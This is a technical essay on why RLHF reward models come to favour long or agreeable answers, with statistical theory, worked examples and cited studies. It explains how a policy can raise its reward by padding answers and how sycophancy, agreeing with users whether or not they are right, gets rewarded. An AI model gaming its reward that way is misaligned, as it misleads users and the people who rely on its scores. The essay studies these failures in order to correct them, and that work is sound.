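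Suppose a reward model must choose between a short and a long answer to the same prompt, and raters prefer the better answer, choosing at random when both are equally good. If the qualities of the two answers are independent given their lengths, raters prefer the answer whose length matches the prompt's request 90% of the time. In this example, a model that has no information about length can only guess, so it is right half the time. A model that adds a fixed bonus for length does no better, because it is right on 90% of the prompts that ask for long answers but only 10% of the others. Adding a separate term for the prompt doesn't help, because that term cancels when the two answers are compared. The model needs an interaction between prompt and length, so that extra words raise the score for prompts that ask for long answers and lower it for the others.

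*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that users sometimes ask for longer and more detailed responses. It gives this as one reason to doubt that human preferences are entirely independent of length.

The example depends on an exact balance. If 70% of prompts asked for long answers, a long answer would be good 66% of the time and a short one 34% of the time. Length would no longer be ancillary, even though what makes an answer good would not have changed. Whether a feature is ancillary depends on the mix of prompts and answers as well as on the feature itself. A developer who finds no association between length and quality in one data set cannot assume the same of the next.

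The rater and length examples differ in what we need to keep. In the rater example, the minimal sufficient statistic is the vote together with the rater's identity, because each of the four combinations supports the two answers to a different degree. In the length example, it is whether the answer matches the request. Once we know that, we no longer need to know whether the answer was long. Cox's definition requires an ancillary statistic to be part of the minimal sufficient statistic, so the rater's identity qualifies but length does not. We still need length to work out whether the answer matches the request, so a developer who deletes it at the start can't recover the minimal sufficient statistic.

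### Ancillary one at a time, informative together

The matching example used yes-or-no features, but the same thing can happen with continuous ones. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation $\rho$ be unknown. Buehler (1979), in *Some Examples of Ancillary Statistics and Their Properties*, calls this a standard example of variables that are separately but not jointly ancillary. Even a million values of $X_1$ alone would give no information about $\rho$, because $X_1$ has the same distribution whatever the correlation is. The same is true of $X_2$. Together, though, the two variables contain all the data's information about $\rho$, and with enough pairs we could estimate it as accurately as we liked.

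The joint density shows where the information is:

$$f_\rho(x_1,x_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2\rho\, x_1x_2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

By the factorisation theorem, the sums of $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ over all pairs are jointly sufficient. The products $x_1x_2$ show whether the two variables tend to have the same sign, and we cannot compute them from the values of either variable alone.

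The principle of conditioning leads to contradictory results here. Given $X_1 = x_1$, $X_2$ is normal with mean $\rho x_1$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so a large $x_1$ makes the effect of $\rho$ easier to see. When $\rho$ is zero, the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish nearby values of a parameter, is $x_1^2$ if we condition on the first variable and $x_2^2$ if we condition on the second. For the pair $(3, 0.1)$ these are 9 and 0.01. The pair is therefore highly informative under one analysis and almost worthless under the other, although both condition on an ancillary statistic. Buehler concludes that the principle does not settle which comparison is relevant. Debabrata Basu, in *The Family of Ancillary Statistics* (1959, reprinted in 2011), made the more general point that a set of ancillary statistics may summarise all the information in a sample.

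Any procedure that tests features one at a time can therefore discard useful ones. A developer might test length for an association with quality, find none, and drop it, then do the same with the type of prompt. Both tests are correct, but in the matching example dropping length alone removes all the available information, because the type of prompt is uninformative without it.

Testing features in pairs is safer but still not enough. Suppose three features each behave like an independent fair coin, and an answer is good when an even number of them come up heads. Knowing any two of the features doesn't help predict quality, even though all three together determine it. The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of features, and real text has far more than three.

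A similar problem arises when a developer checks a finished reward model. Suppose the model adds a point to answers that are long and confident or short and hesitant, and subtracts a point from the other two combinations. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is the same for long and short answers, and the same for confident and hesitant ones. A developer who checked length and confidence separately would find no effect of either, but a policy could still gain two points by making a long, hesitant answer sound confident. Correcting for one feature can also make a reward model rely more on another.

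### When an ancillary statistic is safe to ignore

Basu proved in 1955 that under one extra condition an ancillary statistic has no bearing on a sufficient one. The condition is completeness. A statistic $T$ is complete if the only function of $T$ that averages to zero under every value of the parameter is zero itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[g(T)] = 0 \text{ for all } \theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(T) = 0 \text{ with probability 1}.$$

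It is boundedly complete if this holds for every bounded function $g$. By Basu's theorem, if $T$ is sufficient and boundedly complete, every ancillary statistic $A$ is independent of $T$ for every value of $\theta$.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any set $B$ of possible values for $A$, and let

$$h(t) = P(A \in B \mid T = t), \qquad c = P(A \in B).$$

The function $h$ does not depend on $\theta$ because $T$ is sufficient, and $c$ does not depend on $\theta$ because $A$ is ancillary. Averaging $h(T)$ over the distribution of $T$ gives the overall probability $c$, so $\mathbb{E}_\theta[h(T)-c]=0$ for every $\theta$. Since $h(T)-c$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, bounded completeness implies that it is zero. Learning $T$ therefore does not change the probability that $A$ falls in $B$, and since $B$ was arbitrary, the two statistics are independent.

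Suppose ten raters give marks that are normally distributed around $\theta$ with a known variance. The average mark is sufficient and complete, and the spread of the marks is ancillary, so the two are independent by Basu's theorem. A panel that disagrees widely is no more likely than any other to have an average far from $\theta$, so we can ignore the spread. We could not ignore the gap between the uniform marks from earlier, because it determined how precise the midpoint was.

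Completeness fails in Cox's example. The minimal sufficient statistic there consists of the reading and a variable $I$ that is 1 for the precise instrument and 0 for the crude one, and the function $I - \tfrac12$ averages to zero for every $\theta$ but is never zero. The statistic also contains the ancillary $I$, so the two cannot be independent. Lehmann and Scholz point out that bounded completeness is sufficient for the theorem's conclusion but not necessary, so an ancillary may also be independent of an incomplete statistic, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

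In the matching-length example, completeness does hold. Let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the values of a function when the length matches and when it does not. If the function averages to zero among both good and bad answers, then

$$0.9\,g_1 + 0.1\,g_0 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\,g_1 + 0.9\,g_0 = 0,$$

which forces both values to be zero. Basu's theorem then implies that length is independent of matching among good answers, and also among bad ones. The table confirms it, as matching answers are long half the time in both groups. So the theorem lets us ignore length once we know whether it matches. It does not allow us to discard length before finding out.

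Counting equations suggests that it would be difficult for a developer to claim completeness for a summary of real text. If quality has two levels, good and bad, completeness involves two equations, one for each level. A summary with three or more possible values gives at least three unknowns, so some nonzero function always satisfies both equations. Any summary that distinguishes answers with, say, a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of being good is therefore incomplete. With five levels of quality, a complete summary could have at most five values.

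A continuous quality scale removes this limit, but the developer would need to know how the whole distribution of texts changes with quality. The average of normally distributed marks is complete because the normal model describes every possible distribution of marks exactly. Nobody has a comparable model of the answers that people and language models write, so the theorem gives reward-model developers no practical guarantee.

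### Invariance through compression

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) use information theory to reach a related result. They study a network that turns an input $X$ into an internal representation $Z$ to predict a target $Y$. For a reward model, $X$ is the prompt and response together. They define a nuisance $N$ as something that affects the input but is independent of the target, so $I(Y;N)=0$. A nuisance is the information-theoretic counterpart of an ancillary statistic, although Achille and Soatto do not use that term. A representation is sufficient if $I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$, minimal if it has the smallest $I(Z;X)$ of all sufficient representations, and invariant to the nuisance if $I(Z;N)=0$.

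They prove that every sufficient representation that depends on the nuisance only through the input satisfies

$$I(Z;N) \le I(Z;X) - I(X;Y).$$

The right-hand side is the information the representation keeps about the input beyond what the task requires. The proof starts from the fact that $Z$ depends on $Y$ and $N$ only through $X$, so it carries no more information about the pair than about $X$, and $I(Z;Y,N)\le I(Z;X)$. By the chain rule, $I(Z;Y,N)=I(Z;N)+I(Z;Y\mid N)$. Because $Y$ and $N$ are independent, knowing $N$ cannot reduce the information $Z$ carries about $Y$, so the second term is at least $I(Z;Y)$, which equals $I(X;Y)$ by sufficiency.

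Suppose that an answer is good exactly when its length matches the requested length, and that the input consists only of the type of prompt and the length of the answer. The input holds two bits and the target holds one. A representation that keeps the whole input has an excess of one bit and contains one bit about length. A representation that records only whether the length matches has no excess, so it is independent of length and every other nuisance.

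Achille and Soatto also show that some nuisance comes within a residual $\epsilon$ of the bound, where $\epsilon$ is at most $H(Y\mid X)$, the uncertainty about the target that remains once we know the input. When the input fully determines the target, the residual is zero, and a sufficient representation is invariant to all nuisances if and only if it is minimal. A designer could then obtain invariance without naming any nuisance, by compressing the representation as far as sufficiency allows. Some reward models use an information bottleneck for this purpose.

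The first difficulty is that preference labels are noisy. Achille and Soatto argue that the residual is usually negligible because inputs generally determine their labels, or nearly do. That is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, but when raters choose one answer 73% of the time, 0.84 bits of uncertainty about the label remain after we read both answers. The exact equivalence then no longer follows, and even a minimal representation may retain some information about a nuisance.

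A second limitation is that this kind of invariance holds across a population of prompts and answers, and may not hold when we edit one of them. The representation that records whether length matches the request is statistically independent of length, but for any particular prompt, changing the answer from short to long changes the representation.

For length bias, the most serious limitation is in the definition of a nuisance. If longer answers win 80% of comparisons, knowing which answer is longer supplies 0.28 bits about the label. Length is then not a nuisance for predicting the label, and the theorem does not apply to it. A representation that is sufficient for the label must keep information about length, just as a sufficient score had to when raters liked length for its own sake, and we can now say how much. Let $D$ record which answer is longer. Since $D$ is a function of the input,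 and a sufficient $Z$ contains everything the input reveals about the label, $D$ can be informative about the label only to the extent that $Z$ is informative about $D$:

$$I(Z;D) \ge I(Y;D) = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Compression cannot bring $I(Z;D)$ below this floor without losing information about the label. Targeting true quality instead would not necessarily help, because length can be evidence of quality, and even a perfect measure of quality would then be correlated with length.

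Achille and Soatto considered a definition of nuisance that might avoid the problem, but rejected it as too weak. Under this definition, a nuisance is anything that gives no further information about the target once we know the input, or $I(Y;N\mid X)=0$. Length qualifies because anyone who has the text can count the words, but so does every other property of the text, including whether its facts are correct.

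## Four meanings of "the reward does not depend on length"

A developer who says that a reward model should not depend on length could mean that lengthening an answer must leave its score unchanged, or that long answers must not score higher than short ones on average. A reward model can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Let $R$ be the score of an answer, $L$ its length and $Q$ its true quality, and write $A \perp B \mid C$ when $A$ and $B$ are independent once we know $C$. The developer has at least four conditions to choose from.

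| Name | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual invariance | $r(x,y) = r(x,y')$ if $y'$ differs from $y$ only in length | Editing only the length leaves the score unchanged |
| Independence | $R \perp L$ | Long and short answers have the same distribution of scores |
| Separation | $R \perp L \mid Q$ | Among equally good answers, the score is independent of length |
| Sufficiency | $Q \perp L \mid R$ | Among answers with the same score, quality is independent of length |

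The term "counterfactual invariance" comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). The other three names come from research on fairness in prediction, where $R$ might be a credit score, $Q$ repayment of the loan and $L$ the applicant's race. In the chapter *Classification* of their fairness textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) argue that dozens of proposed statistical criteria reduce to essentially these three.

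Independence resembles ancillarity, with the score as the statistic and length as the unknown. Separation requires the same within each level of quality.

The condition called sufficiency resembles classical sufficiency in that once we know the score, length tells us nothing more about quality. Classical sufficiency is much stronger, because it requires the score to keep everything the whole text reveals about quality. Even a reward model as bad as one that only counts words satisfies the weaker condition, because answers with the same score all have the same length.

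### An example with 100 answers

If half of 100 answers to one prompt are good, and 70% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones are long, then there are 35 good long answers, 15 good short ones, 15 bad long ones and 35 bad short ones. So a long answer is good 70% of the time and a short one 30% of the time.

Suppose 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are good, and a perfect reward model gives every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0. The model satisfies separation, because answers of the same quality get the same score whatever their length. It also satisfies sufficiency, because every answer that scores 1 is good and every answer that scores 0 is bad, whatever their length. It fails independence, because long answers average 0.7 and short ones 0.3. Whether it is counterfactually invariant depends on how changing an answer's length affects its quality. If shortening a good answer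 removes the facts that made it good, its score must fall from 1 to 0, so the model is not invariant.

A developer who looked only at the averages might conclude that this reward model favors longer responses, and subtract from each score the average for responses of that length. The scores would then be as follows.

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Long | 0.3 | −0.7 |

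Long and short answers now both average zero, but two equally good answers differ by 0.4 because of length alone. The correction has created a bias against long answers where there was none. Every good answer still outscores every bad one, so testing how often the model ranks good answers above bad ones would not detect the problem. But a policy trained on this reward would favor short answers. If $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.1, the 0.4-point difference multiplies the odds of a good short answer relative to a good long one by $e^4$, about 55.

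Equal averages are also weaker than independence. Each of the four scores occurs at only one length, so the score reveals whether the answer is long. Full independence requires the reward model to misjudge some answers. Suppose it can give only a high or a low score, and gives the high score to the same share $a$ of long and short answers. Since 70% of long answers are good, it must misjudge at least a share $|a-0.7|$ of them and, by the same reasoning, at least $|a-0.3|$ of the short ones. These shares add up to at least 0.4, so at least 20 of the 100 answers get the wrong score.

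Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) study the general form of this trade-off in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*. They plot how much a representation reveals about the target against how much it reveals about the feature it should ignore. Ideally, it would reveal everything about the target and nothing about the feature, but this may be impossible if the two are dependent. In the example, quality carries 0.12 bits of information about length, so any score that fully reveals quality must carry at least that much information about length.

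### Separation against sufficiency

Real reward models make mistakes. Suppose a judge ignores length and approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, at any length. The judge's verdicts satisfy separation but not sufficiency, because the chance that an answer with a given verdict is good still depends on its length. The judge approves 28 of the 35 good long answers and 3 of the 15 bad long ones, so an approved long answer is good 90% of the time. The table gives this percentage for each combination of verdict and length.

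| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% good | 37% good |
| Short | 63% good | 10% good |

If we use these percentages as scores, we restore sufficiency and get the best estimate of quality from the verdict and the length. But good long answers now average 0.80 and equally good short ones only 0.52, because most short answers are bad.

When quality is correlated with length, only a score that predicts quality perfectly can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. This result became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount the dispute in *The Pokémon Theorem*. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which violates separation.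 The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups, which is sufficiency. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains that ProPublica's data did not meet the unusual conditions under which a score could satisfy both criteria.

Matsui Smola and Smola give a short proof that uses only averages, and it is easy to follow with the numbers above. Let $f(r)$ be the share of good answers among those with score $r$. Under sufficiency this share is the same for long and short answers, so $f(R)$ must average 0.7 among long answers and 0.3 among short ones. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $f(R)$ among good and bad answers. Under separation they do not depend on length, so

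$$0.7\,m_1 + 0.3\,m_0 = 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3\,m_1 + 0.7\,m_0 = 0.3.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $m_1 - m_0 = 1$. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, $m_1$ must be 1 and $m_0$ must be 0. Each score therefore occurs only with good answers or only with bad ones, so the score determines whether an answer is good.

The same averages rule out the other combinations. Independence and sufficiency cannot hold together, because $f(R)$ would need the same average at both lengths. If independence and separation both hold, the score must be unrelated to quality.

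Barocas and colleagues note that the conflict between independence and separation depends on quality having only two levels. Suppose long answers are 25% poor, 50% middling and 25% excellent, while short ones are 40%, 20% and 40%. A judge who approves no poor answers, half of the middling ones and all the excellent ones approves half of the answers at each length (independence) and treats equally good answers alike (separation). By contrast, Barocas and colleagues prove that separation and sufficiency conflict for any number of levels, provided that every combination of quality, length and score can occur.

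Ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency. The best possible estimate of an outcome satisfies sufficiency for every group that can be identified from the input, and Barocas and colleagues note that standard machine learning often comes close without special effort. They conclude that optimal scores generally violate separation. A reward model that cannot judge quality perfectly will therefore tend to favor long answers wherever length is correlated with quality, even if raters don't care about length.

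None of these conflicts arises if length is ancillary for quality. If half of the long answers and half of the short ones were good, the judge's verdicts would satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency at once.

### What invariance to edits implies

Counterfactual invariance concerns versions of an answer that nobody wrote, so developers cannot check it directly from ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues asked which statistical conditions an invariant predictor must satisfy, so that developers could impose those instead. These conditions depend on how the data were generated.

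In some data the text causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. In other data the label causes the text, as when a reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. The theorem distinguishes three cases.

| How the data came about | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Separation |
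| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause may link the feature to the label | Independence |
| The text causes the label, and the data set includes cases depending on both feature and label | Separation |

Separation here means that the prediction is independent of the feature among cases with the same label. The last case also requires the association to be "purely spurious", which means that once we know the feature and the part of the text it does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. The proof starts by noting that an invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the feature does not affect. The causal diagram then shows whether that part is independent of the feature outright or only among cases with the same label.

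Raters read answers before judging them, so in preference data the text causes the label. Suppose paying subscribers receive longer answers and approve of answers more readily. Subscription is then a common cause of length and approval, and an invariant score should be independent of length. If users instead rate long answers only when they like them, the data are subject to selection, and an invariant score should satisfy separation.

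In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) extended the theorem to labels that the feature distorts, so that a recorded label differs from the true one. A rater's taste for length would distort labels in this way. They show that counterfactual invariance is then equivalent to independence, if the association is purely spurious and no causal effects happen to cancel. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. In their causal diagram, length directly influences the rater's choice, and they infer that an invariant score must be independent of length.

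The 100 answers show how this inference can fail. Veitch and colleagues assume the part of the text that the feature does not affect is also statistically independent of the feature. But suppose well-informed writers write longer, more accurate answers. Accuracy is then correlated with length, even though padding an answer does not make it more accurate. Padding would not change a score that measured only accuracy, but long answers would still score higher on average. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary in such cases.

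They also warn that the statistical conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Invariance must hold for each answer, but changes to individual scores can cancel out across a distribution and leave independence intact. Independence can also hold by accident when the data omit some values of the feature, or when the diagram omits a common cause of the feature and the text.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) makes a stronger version of the first point. Suppose that half of the long answers and half of the short ones get a high score. Editing an answer's length might never change its score, or it might always change it. The observed data are the same in both cases, and Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions guarantees that even a small share of scores would stay the same after the edit.

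The earlier rule that gives a point to answers of the requested length is an extreme case. It satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency when prompts are pooled, but it is not counterfactually invariant, which analysing each type of prompt separately would reveal. Pooling can also make a reward appear to depend on length when it doesn't. For example, a harmless bonus for every answer to an essay prompt would make long answers score higher on average.

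Imposing the right statistical condition can still help in practice. Veitch and colleagues attached one of two artificial suffixes to common words in product reviews, so that the suffix predicted the star rating. They then trained a small language model to predict the rating. The rating causes the text here, so separation is the appropriate condition. When they encouraged separation during training, swapping the suffixes afterwards changed only 1.4% of predictions. The best result with independence was 2.8%, and accuracy was much lower. In another experiment, on real reviews where separation was again appropriate, encouraging independence made the model more sensitive to edits.

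### Length and flattery

Counterfactual invariance is hard to apply to length because it is unclear what it means to change only the length. Wang and colleagues remark that it is very hard to create a version of a response that is half as long. Removing half of the words usually removes content, so the quality changes too. Fawkes and Evans show that in almost every causal model with discrete variables, a score that is invariant to a feature can depend only on things that the feature does not affect. If the feature affects everything, the score must be constant. Rewriting an answer at half its length might change nearly every sentence and leave little for an invariant score to depend on. A narrower edit, such as adding a paragraph that repeats earlier points, is easy to make, but readers could reasonably think it makes the answer worse.

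Separation suits length better. It lets the score rise when extra words improve an answer and fall when they are padding, but it rules out any difference in score between equally good long and short answers. Independence makes sense only if length is unrelated to quality among the answers to a prompt.

To apply separation, someone has to judge quality without being influenced by length. Raters' labels are a poor substitute if raters prefer long answers. A long answer can then win approval with lower quality than a short one, so approved long answers will tend to be worse than approved short ones, and scoring the two groups equally would preserve the advantage of length.

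Flattery, in the harmful sense, means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Agreeing is often correct, because users are often right. Suppose that 70% of true answers and 30% of false ones agree with the user. The numbers are then the same as in the length example. Subtracting from each answer's score the average for its group, agreeing or disagreeing, would penalise a true answer by 0.4 points for agreeing.

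Sufficiency would build deference to the user into the reward. With the judge who is right 80% of the time, an approved answer would score 90% if it agrees with the user and 63% if it does not. These scores are accurate estimates of the chance that each answer is true, but they are unhelpful to someone who asks a question to find out whether they are mistaken, because they treat that person's own opinion as evidence.

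Separation is therefore the right statistical condition for flattery too, with truth in place of quality. A true answer should score the same whether or not it agrees with the user. Flattery is also easier to isolate than length, because we can change the opinion in the prompt without changing the answer. Suppose two users ask for the capital of Australia, one suggesting Canberra and the other Sydney. Only score differences within a prompt matter, so we should compare Canberra's lead over Sydney in the two prompts. If the lead is 2 points when the user suggests Canberra and 0.5 when the user suggests Sydney, then truth adds 1.25 points to the lead and agreement adds 0.75 to whichever answer the user suggested.

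*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. In this example, a penalty of 0.75 would make the lead 1.25 in both prompts. A penalty above 2 would make "Sydney" score higher when the user correctly suggested Canberra. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their method on flattery. They built training pairs in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. With an ordinary reward model, the policy counted as sycophantic on 93% of test prompts. Encouraging independence reduced this to 63%. Encouraging independence separately among chosen and rejected answers, which amounts to separation with the label in place of truth, reduced it to 20%. The experiment shows that the method can suppress a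 stock phrase, but because the user in these prompts always suggests the correct answer, it does not test whether a reward model would prefer a true answer that contradicts the user.

The edit test works best for questions with a settled answer. If someone asks which of two novels to read and says they dislike long books, a good answer should consider that. Even on a factual question, a mistaken user may need an explanation that a correct user does not, so a small change in one answer's lead over the other is not always a sign of flattery.

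## Why preference labels cannot show which features are spurious

Separation, the condition that suits both length and flattery, requires a measure of quality that length and agreement do not distort. Most developers have only raters' preference labels, and collecting more of them won't generally reveal which features are spurious, because different causes can produce the same association between a feature and the label.

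A reward model may reward length for any of four reasons, and more than one can apply at once. Raters may reward length themselves. Length and quality may vary together so exactly in the data that no comparison separates them. The model may measure quality imperfectly, in which case length is real evidence of quality. The model may have the wrong form, or its training may stop too early, leaving a weight on length that a better fit would remove.

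### When raters reward the feature

In the earlier example of raters with a taste for length, separating that taste from quality takes some other information about the answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) adds information of this kind to three datasets of human comparisons to study agreement with the user. A language model graded how far each response affirmed the user's claims and whether those claims were valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

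| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have similar results in the top row, but when the user makes an invalid moral claim, the preference for agreement is much weaker in HH-RLHF and stronger in Chatbot Arena. This difference could not be found from the labels alone, because finding it requires a separate judgement of each claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset that rewards agreement for the right reason may teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

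The results also depend on who is choosing. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a hidden trait of the user, such as expertise, biases any estimate of how a feature of the text affects preference if the trait influences both the texts being compared and the choice between them. For example, if experts' questions tend to draw one detailed answer and one short one, while novices' questions draw two of similar length, then most of the evidence about length comes from experts, and novices may not share their taste.

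### When length and quality move together

Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary reward-model training cannot always determine whether an irrelevant property influences raters. Let $S$ be the part of a comparison that depends on how well the responses meet the prompt, and let $A$ be an artifact of the responses, such as a difference in length. Suppose the two are perfectly correlated, so that $A = kS + m$ for some constants $k$ and $m$. If raters ignore the artifact and choose the first response with probability $\sigma(bS + \alpha)$, then

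$$\sigma(bS + \alpha) = \sigma\big((b-k)\,S + A + (\alpha - m)\big).$$

The right-hand side describes raters who give the artifact a weight of 1. Every label has the same probability in both cases, so no number of labels can distinguish them.

For example, suppose that every 200 extra words come with exactly one extra point of quality. A reward model that scores quality, one that gives 0.005 points per word, and any average of the two would then fit the data equally well. Their scores differ only when someone pads an answer with 200 empty words, which adds nothing to the first model's score and a full point to the second's.

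*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) includes a small simulation with this structure. Each of its five items has three causal features, which determine quality, and one spurious feature. In the training comparisons, the spurious feature and one of the causal features always differ by the same amount. The true weight is 0.1 on that causal feature and 0 on the spurious one, but the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them equally, so each ends up near 0.05.

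The proof by Liu and colleagues covers only perfect correlation. When the correlation is weaker, some pairs separate length from quality, but they may be rare. If the correlation is $\rho$, the variance of the estimated weight on length is roughly $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be with uncorrelated features. That factor is 2.8 when the correlation is 0.8 and 50 when it is 0.99. At 0.99, a developer would need about fifty times as many comparisons to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

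Correlations this strong occur in realistic data. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three quality levels (intermediate, good and excellent) and asked 51 practising lawyers to compare them. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time, which could reflect good judgement or a preference for length.

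The researchers regenerated the weaker document in 300 of the comparisons, making it longer than the excellent document by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but the same lawyers chose it only 43.7% of the time in the new pairs.

If the reversal flipped the effect of length, $L$, and left the effect of everything else, $Q$, unchanged, we can write the two win rates as $0.5 + Q + L$ and $0.5 + Q - L$. Length then contributes 13.3 percentage points and everything else contributes 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original preference above chance. This estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for the share due to everything else runs from 6% to 57%. Yang and colleagues also warn that they have not measured length bias as such. The longer documents may contain more useful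 analysis, and writing to a word count may change quality in other ways. They broke the link between length and the quality they requested, but had no independent measure of the documents' actual quality.

### When length is evidence of quality

As noted earlier, a reward model that cannot judge quality perfectly tends to favor long answers even if raters ignore length. An example shows how large the effect can be. Let true quality $q$ have variance 1. The model does not see $q$ itself. It sees an imperfect reading of it, $c$, and the length $L$:

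$$c = q + \text{noise of variance } 1, \qquad L = 0.8\,q + \text{noise of variance } 0.36.$$

All the variables are normal with mean zero, and the two noises are independent. The best linear predictor of quality, $a\,c + b\,L$, satisfies

$$2a + 0.8\,b = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,a + b = 0.8,$$

which gives $a = 0.26$ and $b = 0.59$. Length gets more than twice the weight of the direct reading because, in this example, it is the more precise guide to quality. A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons by perfect raters would weight the two in the same proportion.

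This is correct for prediction. The table shows how often each score ranks two random answers in the right order, first with lengths as they were in training and then with lengths that vary just as much but are unrelated to quality.

| Score | Lengths as in training | Lengths unrelated to quality |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ alone | 75% | 75% |
| $0.26\,c + 0.59\,L$ | 83% | 62% |

Using length raises accuracy from 75% to 83% on the training distribution. But a policy can then raise its score by 0.59 points for each standard deviation of length it adds as padding, without improving the answer. If padding destroys the link between length and quality, the score that uses length becomes less accurate than the one that ignores it.

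A feature can be good evidence of quality and still be a bad thing to reward. A long queue outside a restaurant is evidence that the food is good, but paying restaurants for the length of their queues would mostly encourage slow service. Rewarding a feature of answers likewise changes how the policy writes them, whereas a predictor can take the way people write answers as given.

More comparisons would leave the weights at 0.26 and 0.59, but a more accurate measurement of quality would change them. If the noise in $c$ had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the weights would be 0.78 and 0.17. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) also studies causal features that the model observes only in part, and treats them as one source of wrong rewards, alongside distracting features and noisy preferences.

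Moya and colleagues tested a neural network in a similar situation. A hidden quality variable determined the preferences, and the network saw only a scrambled mixture of noisy signs of quality and spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlation at test time, accuracy stayed at about 25% even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### A theorem about unlimited data

Moya and colleagues also give a general argument that training puts weight on spurious features however much data there is. They take the score to be a weighted sum of features. Let $\mu$ be the average of the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of average products of these differences. When score differences are small, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line, and the best-fitting weights $\theta$ of an ordinary reward model satisfy

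$$\Sigma\,\theta = 2\mu.$$

With one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the weight on the spurious feature is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

The term with $\mu_s$, which the paper calls mean bias, is present when chosen answers are, say, longer on average. The term with $\Sigma_{cs}$, which it calls correlation leakage, is present when length is correlated with quality. Under the paper's Theorem 4.1, $\theta_s$ is "generically" nonzero if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero. This means it can be zero only for exceptional combinations of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which would almost never arise if we picked the two at random. The theorem requires $\Sigma$ to be invertible, so it doesn't cover perfect correlation.

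Those exceptional combinations include the textbook case. Suppose the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model on these same features, with true weights $w$ that give length nothing. Take a pair whose features differ by $d$. The first response wins with probability $\sigma(w \cdot d)$, so the chosen response's features exceed the rejected one's by an average of

$$d\,\big(2\sigma(w\cdot d) - 1\big) \approx \tfrac12\, d\,(d \cdot w).$$

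Averaging over pairs gives $\mu \approx \tfrac12 \Sigma w$. Substituting this into the best-fit equation gives $\theta = w$, so length gets no weight.

Suppose the differences in quality and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the true weights are 1 and 0. Then $\mu_c = 0.5$ and $\mu_s = 0.4$. Chosen answers are longer, and length is correlated with quality, so both of the theorem's conditions hold. But the numerator of $\theta_s$ is proportional to $1 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0$. The two terms cancel because chosen answers are longer by exactly the amount their higher quality predicts.

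The cancellation holds even without the straight-line approximation. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the true weights maximise the expected likelihood exactly, and if $\Sigma$ is invertible, no other weights do. Theorem 4.1 holds for any $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but labels from a correct model make $\mu$ depend on $\Sigma$. Training can give length a lasting weight only if that relationship fails.

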